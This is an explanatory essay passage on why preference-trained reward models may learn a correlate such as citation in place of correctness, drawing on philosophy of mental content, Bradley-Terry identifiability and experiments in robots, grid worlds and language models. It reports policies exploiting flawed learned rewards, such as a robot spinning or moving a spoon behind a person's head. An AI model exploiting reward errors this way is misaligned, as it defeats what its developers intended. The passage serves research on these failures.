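A network can also contain the relevant information without following the rule. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to add numbers of up to 15 digits and used a simple classifier to read the last digit of a sum from the model's internal state. The classifier succeeded 12.7% of the time after ordinary training and 84.8% after extra training on the structure of numbers. But even with the extra training, the model got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than any it had trained on.

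### What training selected

The missing standard of error might come from the model's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories, known as teleosemantics, that explain what a state represents by the functions of the systems that produce or use it. On the usual view, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland keeps this function even if it can no longer secrete any. History therefore allows for malfunction in a way that present dispositions do not. Some theorists count learning as a form of selection, and training a network is at least similar, since it keeps changes that reduce the loss.

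The standard example is the leopard frog. When a small dark object moves across the frog's field of view, a state in its visual system triggers its tongue. In the wild, such objects are often flies, which the frog eats. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes three candidates for what this state represents: a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. All three help explain why the state benefited the frog's ancestors, which tracked small dark moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food.

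What counts as a mistake depends on what a detector represents. When a frog snaps at an airgun pellet, its detector has made a mistake if it represents flies or food, but not if it represents small dark moving things. When the frog snaps at an edible beetle, the detector has made a mistake if it represents flies, but not if it represents food.

Karen Neander thinks the frog's state represents a small dark moving thing, because a frog that snaps at a pellet has nothing wrong with it. Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal, whose success depends on food rather than on darkness or movement. Bergman thinks both approaches go too far. If the immediate trigger determines the content, the state might represent a pattern of light on the frog's retina, and if success determines it, the content becomes absurdly specific. Neander gives the example of a male hoverfly chasing a female.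 If the chase succeeds only when it leads to surviving offspring, he misrepresents her whenever she is infertile or a bat is about to eat her.

In a reward model with a citation detector, a citation triggers the high score, just as a small dark moving thing triggers the frog's tongue. The high score matched the label because the answer was correct, just as the snap was worthwhile because it caught food. A high score for a well-referenced falsehood is therefore a mistake if the detector represents correctness, but not if it represents citation.

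Many philosophers have tried to use a distinction from Elliott Sober to choose between the candidate contents in the frog example. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) examines this distinction. Sober's example is a toy with three levels, separated by layers with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. Shaking the toy sends the small red balls to the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls and *of* small balls, but selection only *for* smallness, because the balls got through the holes due to their size, not their colour. A small ball of another colour would also have reached the bottom, but a large red one would not.

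By this reasoning, the frog's detector was selected for detecting flies, and the small dark shape mattered only because flies looked like that. If small dark moving things had been pellets, the detector would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles.

Artiga replies that the frog argument differs from Sober's test. Sober changes a feature of the balls and asks whether the same result would follow. The frog argument also changes the result, because a detector for red triangles is not the detector that frogs have. Frogs with their actual detector would probably have died out if flies had not been dark moving things, and also if flies had not been nutritious. Both features helped cause the detector's survival, whereas the colour of the balls had no effect on the result. Sober's distinction separates causes from features that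 merely accompany them, but it can't be used to choose between two causes.

Artiga also argues that the frog reasoning makes content depend on irrelevant facts. If flies had lacked the proteins that frogs need, frogs might have evolved to hunt other animals that had them, or they might have kept eating flies and adapted to different proteins. The outcome depends partly on how fast or poisonous the other animals were, which seems to have nothing to do with what frogs' detectors represent now.

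The distinction does exclude some candidate concepts for a reward model. Suppose every preferred answer in the training pairs was written on a Tuesday, and nothing in the text depends on the day. Training would have favoured high scores for Tuesday's answers, but it kept the citation bonus because of both citation and correctness, not because of the day. If the cited answers had been wrong, the labels would have counted against the bonus, and if the correct answers had not contained citations, the bonus would not have helped to predict the labels.

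One response is to accept that the detector has no single content. Bergman defends this by comparison with vague words such as "tall", which seem meaningful without a precise boundary. Bergman's later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but still defends indeterminacy and points out that it need not mean that every interpretation is acceptable. On this view, it might be indeterminate whether the detector represents correctness or citation, but the detector definitely does not represent the day of the week.

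### What the designer intended

A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still measures temperature, because its maker built it to do so. One could likewise say that a reward model's score represents correctness because its designer built it for that purpose. This view challenges premise 2 because it appeals to a fact outside both the training record and the network. It also provides a standard of error, under which a high score for a well-referenced falsehood is wrong however the network arrived at it.

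The designer's intention is the same whether training produces a model that scores correctness or one that scores citation. So the intention can make it true that both models ought to score correctness, but not that either has learned to do so. The sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the designer had correctness in mind rather than some quus-like variant. Kripke imagines someone answering that the rule is engraved on their mind as if on a slate, and the sceptic replies that one can misread an engraving too. This second objection applies to all human thought, so it is no reason for special doubt about reward models.

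Kripke's solution appeals to a community whose members correct one another. Barman and colleagues observe that a language model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which they call a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. Unlike a benchmark, a designer who keeps checking a reward model's scores can judge outputs that nobody foresaw.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend a broader view, externalism, on which factors outside the network fix the content of AI states. They imagine a system, SmartCredit, that gives Lucie a score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Seeing the network's roughly 150,000 connections does not help her. The training history is more informative, because developers adjusted the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions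 of past cases. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to judge political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever start from the thought that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of this causal history. They also argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings and need adapting for AI.

Externalism explains how SmartCredit can be wrong about Lucie. But the same labels could produce either a citation scorer or a correctness scorer, depending on the random starting weights. If the models' shared history determines what their scores represent, then both models' scores represent correctness, and the citation scorer is bad at judging it. Knowing what the scores represent would therefore not tell the designer which model they had.

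### Whether one rule is more natural

In the 1980s David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that things sharing them really resemble one another. Green things are alike in colour, but a green emerald observed in 1990 and a blue sapphire first observed in 2010 are both grue by the definition above. Lewis proposed that when several meanings fit someone's use of a word equally well, naturalness helps determine which one it has. On his view, "green" means green rather than grue, and "plus" means addition rather than quus.

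Kripke rejects a related appeal to simplicity because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is such a fact. Lewis avoids this objection by treating naturalness as part of what makes a word mean what it does, not as evidence about its meaning. Goodman's example raises another difficulty, which is that the property that seems simpler depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Lewis would answer that a property's naturalness doesn't depend on the words people have for it. His solution therefore requires an objective ranking of properties.

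Even if it does, naturalness rules out contrived rivals, such as a score for answers that are "correct if written before 2050, and cited otherwise", but not citation itself. Citation is an ordinary property, and arguably a simpler one than correctness because one can see it in the text. If ties go to the simpler property, the model counts as having learned citation. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, notes that distinguishing natural properties from grue-like ones is a general problem in philosophy, so theories of content shouldn't be blamed for leaving it unsolved. The possibility that a reward model scores citation is a special reason to distrust it, whereas grue-like rivals threaten every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

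What is simple for a person may also differ from what is simple for a network. Barman and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. With ordinary inputs, it got no sums right when the numbers had 23 or 24 digits. When the researchers added a scheme that marked each digit's column, it got 34.2% right, although the scheme contained no instructions for adding or carrying. How a network extends its training examples therefore depends on its design, and researchers have to measure this by experiment.

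### Computing, representing and predicting

Someone who asks what a reward model has learned may want to know one of three things. The first is what the model computes, meaning which scores it gives to which texts and by what operations. The weights determine this. The second is what the scores represent, and therefore which of them are mistakes. The sceptic's argument is strongest here, and teleosemantics leaves at least two possible answers in the citation example. The third is how the model will score new cases, such as the answers that a policy will write.

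A designer mainly needs to know how the model will score new cases. In the earlier hard-question example, the policy came to produce mostly well-referenced falsehoods because of the scores and the starting policy, regardless of what the scores represented.

The designer's problem is therefore closer to Goodman's than to Kripke's. Every text has a definite score, but nobody can run the model on every text, so the designer has to infer how it will score untested outputs from how it scored tested ones. Knowing what the model computes makes this inference more reliable. If the designer finds a part of the model that adds 2 points for any citation, true or false, they can expect well-referenced falsehoods to get the bonus, even if the policy hasn't written any yet.

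## What preference labels leave open

Maximum likelihood can determine only facts about the scores that affect the probability of some recorded choice. In the citation example, the labels therefore leave open how a wrong answer with a citation compares with a correct answer without one.

### What comparisons determine

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own added constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as

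r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and C is any function of the prompt. If a reward model gives 7 to an answer about autumn leaves and 3 to an answer about boiling eggs, it does not follow that the first answer is better. This caused a practical problem for Eisenstein and colleagues, who wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or the lowest of their scores. Those statistics are meaningless if each model has its own constants, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The constants are harmless when a single reward model trains a policy. In the best-policy formula, they multiply every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels out because the probabilities must sum to one.

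Comparisons also leave open how two items relate if no chain of comparisons connects them. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, no number of these comparisons provides evidence about whether B is better than C. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) restates the classical result that a fixed set of items has determinate scores, up to a constant, if and only if the comparisons connect them all. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) explains that a finite best fit also requires a chain of recorded wins from every item to every other. If A always beats B, the likelihood keeps rising as A's lead grows, so no finite lead is best.

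By this standard, a chatbot's training comparisons are mostly disconnected from one another, since each covers one prompt and a pair of answers. A reward model can still score new answers because it computes scores from features that many texts share. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the classical limits still apply here, so comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. In the citation example, every pair sets an answer with both features against an answer with neither, so no pair compares one feature with the other.

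### Two weights and one equation

A small calculation shows how much this leaves open. Let correctness q be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let citation c be 2 for an answer with a source and 0 for one without. Suppose the reward model computes

r = a × q + b × c

and training sets the weights a and b. In every training pair, the preferred answer is 1 higher in q and 2 higher in c, so its lead is a + 2b. The likelihood depends on this sum alone, and infinitely many pairs of weights give the same sum.

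Something other than fit has to choose among them. Suppose, for illustration, that training finds the smallest weights, measured by a² + b², that give a lead of 1. These are a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Citation then contributes 0.8 of the lead, or 80%, although the designer never asked for it. Scaling the weights up to give a lead of 5 makes them a = 1 and b = 2. A correct answer without a citation now scores 1 and a wrong answer with a citation scores 4, so the formula gives the correct answer a sigmoid(−3) chance of winning, about 5%. Other weights with the same lead on the training pairs give very different results:

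| Weights | Lead in every training pair | Lead of a correct, uncited answer over a wrong, cited one | Predicted chance that the correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5, b = 0 | 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| a = 2.5, b = 1.25 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 5 | −3 | 4.7% |
| a = 0, b = 2.5 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |

The 80% share comes from the units. If a citation counted as 1 instead of 2, the smallest weights would be equal, and the model would give the two answers in the discriminating case the same score. The raters' labels would not change.

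More pairs from the same source would not distinguish between the four rows of the table, because each pair would add another term that depends only on a + 2b. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that labels can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one at any sample size. A pair whose answers differed in only one feature would supply a second equation.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse rewards that are weighted sums of any number of features. They prove that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows, where the error is measured by how much it changes the reward differences within the compared pairs. If those differences depend on two weights a and b only through a + 2b, then raising a by 2 and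 lowering b by 1 changes none of them. An error in that direction therefore counts as zero and can persist however many such comparisons are collected.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that the true weights sum to zero, which helps make them unique. The weights the designer wants here, a = 5 and b = 0, break this assumption. Imposing it anyway would select a = −5 and b = 5, a model that deducts points for correctness. The assumption can produce a unique answer, but it doesn't supply the information that the missing comparison would.

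### What unlimited data would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what a learner could infer from unlimited data of various kinds. They call a reward function partially identifiable when other reward functions would produce the same data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that produce the same data lead to the same result. The constant for each prompt is harmless in this sense because it does not affect the best policy. The ambiguity between correctness and citation is not harmless, since the two scores fit the same training labels but produced very different policies in the hard-question example.

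Their theorems cover systems that act over many steps and collect reward at each one. If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and compare every possible stretch of behaviour with every other, unlimited data would determine the reward for every step that can occur. If raters see only whole episodes, each beginning from a permitted starting point, even unlimited data would not determine the reward for steps that no episode can reach. It would also leave open any shift of reward between steps that changes every episode's total by the same amount, which is a form of potential shaping. Lamparth and colleagues note that for a chatbot that gives a single answer, potential shaping amounts to the constant for each prompt.

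Noise in raters' choices can reveal the size of an option's lead, meaning how far its total reward exceeds the other option's. If raters always choose the option with the higher total, the data reveal only an order, and a lead of 0.1 looks the same as a lead of 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a rater picks one option 73% of the time, its lead is 1. The size of the lead affects the trained policy. With β at 0.5, raising a lead from 2 to 4 multiplies the answer's relative probability by a further factor of about 55. Two reward models can therefore rank all answers identically and still train different policies. However, recovering leads from noise requires raters to judge each pair many times and to make errors in the pattern that the formula assumes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

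The theorem about comparing every stretch of behaviour assumes that raters see every possible pair. For a chatbot, that would include pairs of correct answers without citations and wrong answers with them. The citation data are more like the case with unreachable steps, where no data constrain the reward for those steps. This does no harm if the policy stays in the same environment, because it can't reach them. But a chatbot can write the kinds of answers that its reward model's training data lacked.

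Skalse and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. If the two environments allow very different situations, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's tendencies. They prove that small differences between environments can have a similar effect for rewards that depend on the outcome of each step as well as the action. Combining several kinds of data can help when each settles something the others leave open, but most of the kinds they examined have similar gaps.

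### Low error and a poor policy

A reward that is not fully determined may be unsafe to use even if its error on new test answers is very low. Lamparth and colleagues summarise a result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) as showing that a limit on a reward model's expected error cannot in general guarantee low regret. Regret is the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best policy available.

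The earlier example of a one-in-a-million answer, which took over the policy's output because it scored 2 points more than everything else, shows how this can happen. Suppose the answer is useless and should have scored 2 points less than everything else. The reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's answers would be only 0.000016, because an error of 4 points occurs once in a million answers. A test of a few thousand answers would probably miss the error, but the trained policy would give this useless answer almost every time.

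*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves an upper bound on regret that depends on the reward's error on the sampled answers and on a coverage factor. This factor can grow without limit when the relevant policies often produce answers that are rare in the sample. In the example, the trained policy produces the useless answer about a million times as often as the starting policy did. The bound does not show that harm will occur, but it explains why low average error is not enough to rule it out. For a related reason, tests on a fixed set of answers cannot certify a repair to a reward model.

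The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. This helps the reward model's training answers cover what the policy produces if the starting policy generated those answers, but Eisenstein and colleagues say it generally did not. Some recent methods for training models to reason omit the penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

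Zhu and colleagues prove that in some problems, a policy that always picks the answer with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. In the same problems, a pessimistic method, which marks down answers that are rare in the data, has a loss that shrinks as the data grow, but it needs good answers to be well represented. Every row of the table above puts a correct, cited answer 5 points ahead of a wrong, uncited one, so a pessimistic policy could safely choose the correct, cited answer when it is available. A hard question might offer only a correct answer without a citation and a wrong answer with one. Neither kind appears in the training pairs, so pessimism gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

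*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports three simulated robot tasks in which reward models had high accuracy but the policies trained on them performed poorly. The researchers had written the true reward for each task, so they could use it to generate the preference labels and later to evaluate the policies. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons.

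| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate when trained on the learned reward | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one, so the poor results were not due to a failure to optimise the score. In the feeding task, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. On those attempts, the distance from spoon to mouth closely tracks the signed difference between their positions, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so it kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon behind the person's head. These tasks show that a reward model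 can rank 97% of test pairs correctly and still train a bad policy, but they are far simpler than writing answers and can't show how often such failures occur in chatbots.

### When the match is imperfect

In real data, two features rarely match perfectly. Suppose correctness and citation favour the same answer in 98% of pairs and opposite answers in the other 2%, and raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time in both groups. Unlimited data would then determine the weights. An 80% chance corresponds to a lead of about 1.39, so a + 2b = 1.39 for the pairs where the features agree, and a − 2b = 1.39 for the pairs where they disagree. Both equations hold only if a is 1.39 and b is 0, so citation gets no weight.

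If citation always matches the intended concept, no number of preference pairs can determine a − 2b. When the match is 98%, only about 20 of every 1,000 pairs provide information about a − 2b, so the standard error of the estimate is about 0.56 with 1,000 pairs and about 0.06 with 100,000. A real reward model has far more than two features to separate, and some may disagree with the intended concept much less often than citation does here.

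Overall test accuracy is a poor guide to which feature a reward model scores. On new pairs from the same source, a model that scores only correctness would match 80.0% of the labels. A model that scores only citation would match 80% of the labels where the features agree and 20% where they disagree, or 78.8% overall. With 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, larger than the gap between them. If a developer tested each model on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the citation model would have the higher measured accuracy about a quarter of the time.

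Testing both models on the same pairs is much more informative than using separate test sets. The models choose the same answer in about 980 of the 1,000 pairs, so those pairs cannot favour either model. On the remaining 20 or so, the correctness model should match about 16 labels and the citation model about 4. If the two were equally good on these pairs, the correctness model would match 16 or more out of 20 only about 0.6% of the time. Separate test sets would have to be about 16 times as large to compare the models as precisely.

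But this method works only if the developer has both models or knows which pairs to examine. Normally the developer has one reward model with an accuracy of, say, 79%. The developer does not know that noisy labels limit even a perfect model to 80%, and cannot tell from the accuracy that the model is scoring citations. To find the 20 useful pairs, the developer has to suspect citation in particular and sort the answers by it.

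Tien and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the reaching task. The true reward depended on the arm's distance from the target and a penalty on its actions, but the reward model also received irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds. Removing these inputs improved the policy drastically but improved test accuracy only slightly. They take the slight gain as a sign that the labels contained some evidence against the irrelevant inputs, as one would expect from an imperfect match. Across their experiments, accuracy on new pairs did not closely track the quality of the trained policy, and sometimes higher accuracy came with a worse policy.

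Another approach is to train several reward models on the same labels and look for cases where they disagree, which does not require naming a correlate in advance. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. At the largest size, the models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on chatbot dialogue, with standard deviations below 1 point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been near ties, but models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen outputs significantly lower scores than the model that had chosen them. In the summarisation task, disagreement also grew as a policy was trained against one of the models. The labels therefore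 did not fully determine these scores, which partly depended on random differences in training.

Disagreement between reward models can show a developer which pairs of responses to examine, but agreement is weak evidence that the models are right. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all the models in a group shared, such as high scores for a long-winded reply that did not answer the question. If all the models reward citations, they will also reward them in wrong answers, and comparing the models will not reveal the problem.

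## Which of the candidate features training picks

When several features fit the labels equally well, which one training picks depends on factors such as the training method, the network's design and what the network learned before it saw any preferences. In the two-weight calculation, favoring small weights gave citation 80% of the lead. Real reward models have millions or billions of weights, so researchers study the choice by experiment, either writing the true reward themselves or varying one factor while holding the others fixed.

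### Simulated robots with a known reward

The three robot tasks described earlier come from an experiment of the first type. For each task, Tien and colleagues had a policy trained on the true reward make a set share of its moves at random, ranging from none to all. This produced 324 attempts of very mixed quality per task. Pairing every attempt with every other gave the 52,326 comparisons. The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers.

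The scores after a million steps of reinforcement learning show how far the learned reward diverged from the true reward. The two rewards are in different units, so only scores under the same reward can be compared.

| Task | Learned reward of the policy trained on it | Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | True reward of the policy trained on the learned reward | True reward of the policy trained on it |
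|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding a person | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Scratching an itch | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. High-reward states in the training attempts had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then made the robot spin so much faster than in any of those attempts that speed outweighed everything else in the reward, despite its small weight. Yet the same reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data.

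Joint speed is a distractor, an input that has no influence on the true reward. In the reaching task, the policy got worse almost linearly as more distractors were left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misused input there, the signed difference, does affect the true reward through the distance. A reward model can therefore build a correlate from relevant inputs, even after a developer deletes every irrelevant one.

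Imperfect labels made the policies much worse, although test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, gave less weight to the early part of an attempt, skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, or gave the wrong label 10% of the time. The Bradley-Terry rater mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and the resulting reward model was at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on perfect labels.

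EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations, helps to explain this. On the training attempts in the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). On the situations that policies reached during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Adding more noisy pairs appeared to make the policy worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed about the same. Taking a majority vote of several raters on each pair might have worked better, but the study did not test that.

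The researchers also hid information about the food from the reward model in the feeding task. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained with a comparable reward model that had full information succeeded 97% of the time. (These runs were separate from the main experiment, where the success rate with full information was 60%.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the task was still possible. A similar gap arises when chatbot raters look up whether an answer is correct but the reward model receives only the answer's text. If the text and the model's own knowledge don't show whether the answer is correct, the model can only score features that accompany correctness.

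More data helped in some tasks. The feeding robot's success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. The scratching robot's success rate never rose above about 1%. In a fifth task, where a simulated animal runs, the reward model was roughly right with the two larger datasets. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

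### The same data with different outcomes

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, deliberately built correlates into six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, an agent crosses the grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded attempts go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, a coincidence holds 90% of the time in training and disappears in testing. For example, the key the agent has to fetch is usually yellow in training.

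Their remedy, IMPEC, changes which attempts the rater compares. It looks for the attempt whose place in a ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights, then finds that place with a few comparisons. Each placement implies which attempt is preferred when the new one is paired with any other in the ranking, so a small number of comparisons yields many training pairs.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava, and from 3.5 to 7.2 in a version where the goal moves. It made little difference in fetching keys (10.6 to 11.5) or finding a door (1.6 to 1.7). Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

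The spread between runs may be more informative than the averages. In the lava task, the standard deviation was 12.8 with ordinary preference learning and 2.0 with IMPEC. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how often a run learned to reward the correlate. Under ordinary training, some random seeds led to the right goal and others to the wrong one, so which feature a reward model learns can depend partly on chance.

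Robot studies and grid worlds differ greatly from chatbots, and later work has extended the finding more than it has repeated the experiments. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that learned rewards often rely on features that merely accompany the preferred behaviour, and fail when the correlation disappears or reverses. Its method, which gives the model raters' stated reasons, achieved up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of the alternatives under such shifts. This supports the general finding but does not confirm the earlier studies' exact figures.

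### What a reward model inherits

Chatbot reward models usually start as language models pretrained on a great deal of text. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task, which had similar test accuracy but often chose different outputs. The design of the experiment shows where much of the difference came from. At each of three sizes, the researchers pretrained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preferences, again with different seeds.

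Models from other pretraining runs gave lower scores to the outputs that a reward model had chosen, but models from the same run tended to overrate them too. Many of the errors were therefore specific to a pretraining run, which ended before the network received any preference labels. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a workshop version of the work by Eisenstein et al., adds that the pretraining seed also heavily influenced the policies trained on these rewards.

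Errors that all the reward models shared also appeared in the trained policies. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. Combining several reward models did not remove these failures, which suggests that the data or the shared design favoured the same correlates in every run.

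Changing the family of language models a reward model is built on has a more systematic effect than changing the seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They used 54 variations of a request to name the best or worst thing ever in one word, and compared the scores of words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "love" and "friendship". For the best thing, the Llama models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

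To trace the difference back to the language models, the researchers rearranged the best-policy formula. If training on a reward r turns one model into another, then

r(y) = β × log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + a constant.

One can apply this to any two language models and ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio gives extreme values to junk words that neither model would produce, so the researchers multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. Among about 85,000 words and word fragments, "Freedom" then ranked first and "Love" second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The pretrained models' probabilities for achievement and relationship words showed the same split.

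The ten reward models also differed in their developers and data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma with identical settings. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between the two models narrowed at first, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Other pairs learned from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons in a different dataset, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. Two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still had a large gap between them, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

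Nobody can say whether love or freedom is the correct answer, so these experiments do not show a correlate displacing an intended concept. They show that a base model's existing associations determine the score when the labels provide little relevant evidence, as is presumably true of ordinary preference data and one-word answers to such questions. The labels in the citation example likewise do not show how to score correct answers without citations, so a base model's associations could determine those scores too.

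### Simplicity

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, and often instead of them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this as data compression. The total cost of a hypothesis is

bits needed to describe the rule + bits needed to describe the labels, given the rule.

A more complex rule wins only if its better predictions save more bits in encoding the labels than its longer description adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule for correctness takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule for citation. In the earlier example of an imperfect match, the correctness rule agreed with 80% of labels and the citation rule with 78.8%. The correctness rule then saves about 0.023 bits per comparison, so it needs about 430,000 comparisons to make up the 10,000 bits. If the two features always coincide,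 it saves nothing, and the citation rule wins at any sample size.

The same theory predicts that less data is sometimes safer. If the unreliable feature is the more complicated one, a small dataset may not justify learning it. Marty and colleagues therefore do not conclude that more data always favours the intended concept.

Tien and colleagues' scratching task is consistent with this account. A successful scratch requires contact with the target, movement since the last contact and limited force. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to identify a successful scratch, but the model failed even with more data, a larger network and perfect labels. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. They suspect that the original model relied on correlations involving just a few variables.

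What counts as simple depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, either of which could predict the label. A standard network relied mostly on the digit. Changing only the activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input, shifted the preference towards one part of the image or the other. The training algorithm therefore does not inevitably produce simplicity bias, although with enough training the networks still came to rely mainly on simple features.

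### Strength in the pretrained representation

Pretraining can make a complicated feature easy to use. Sarcasm has no simple description in terms of letters, but a language model may already represent it in a form that a small added layer can detect.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested how much this matters. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had a target feature and in a negative tone otherwise. A second feature accompanied the target in training. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the correlate was the word "review" before the rating. To measure how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature, they trained a classifier for it and calculated how many bits it took to encode the classifier and the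 labels.

When training contained no prompts that separated the target from its correlate, the policies followed the target more reliably in tasks where it was easier to detect. The researchers then added prompts that had the correlate without the target. With the easiest target, the policy did well on such prompts without training on any. With three harder targets, these prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. In the hardest task, which involved counting blank spaces, training on so many of these prompts also made the policy often behave as if the target were never present.

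These policies misread prompts, and the error does not come from the model that scored their tone, so this is goal misgeneralisation under the earlier distinction. The result probably applies to reward models too, because developers train them in much the same way as in supervised fine-tuning, where Lovering and colleagues had found the same bias. Cruz and colleagues based their design on that study.

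As in the addition experiments, a network may represent the intended feature without using it. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), researchers pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then fine-tuned them on labels that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. Models with little pretraining strongly favoured the superficial rule, even though they could learn the grammatical rule from unambiguous labels and so did represent the relevant feature. Models came to prefer the grammatical rule only with much more pretraining.

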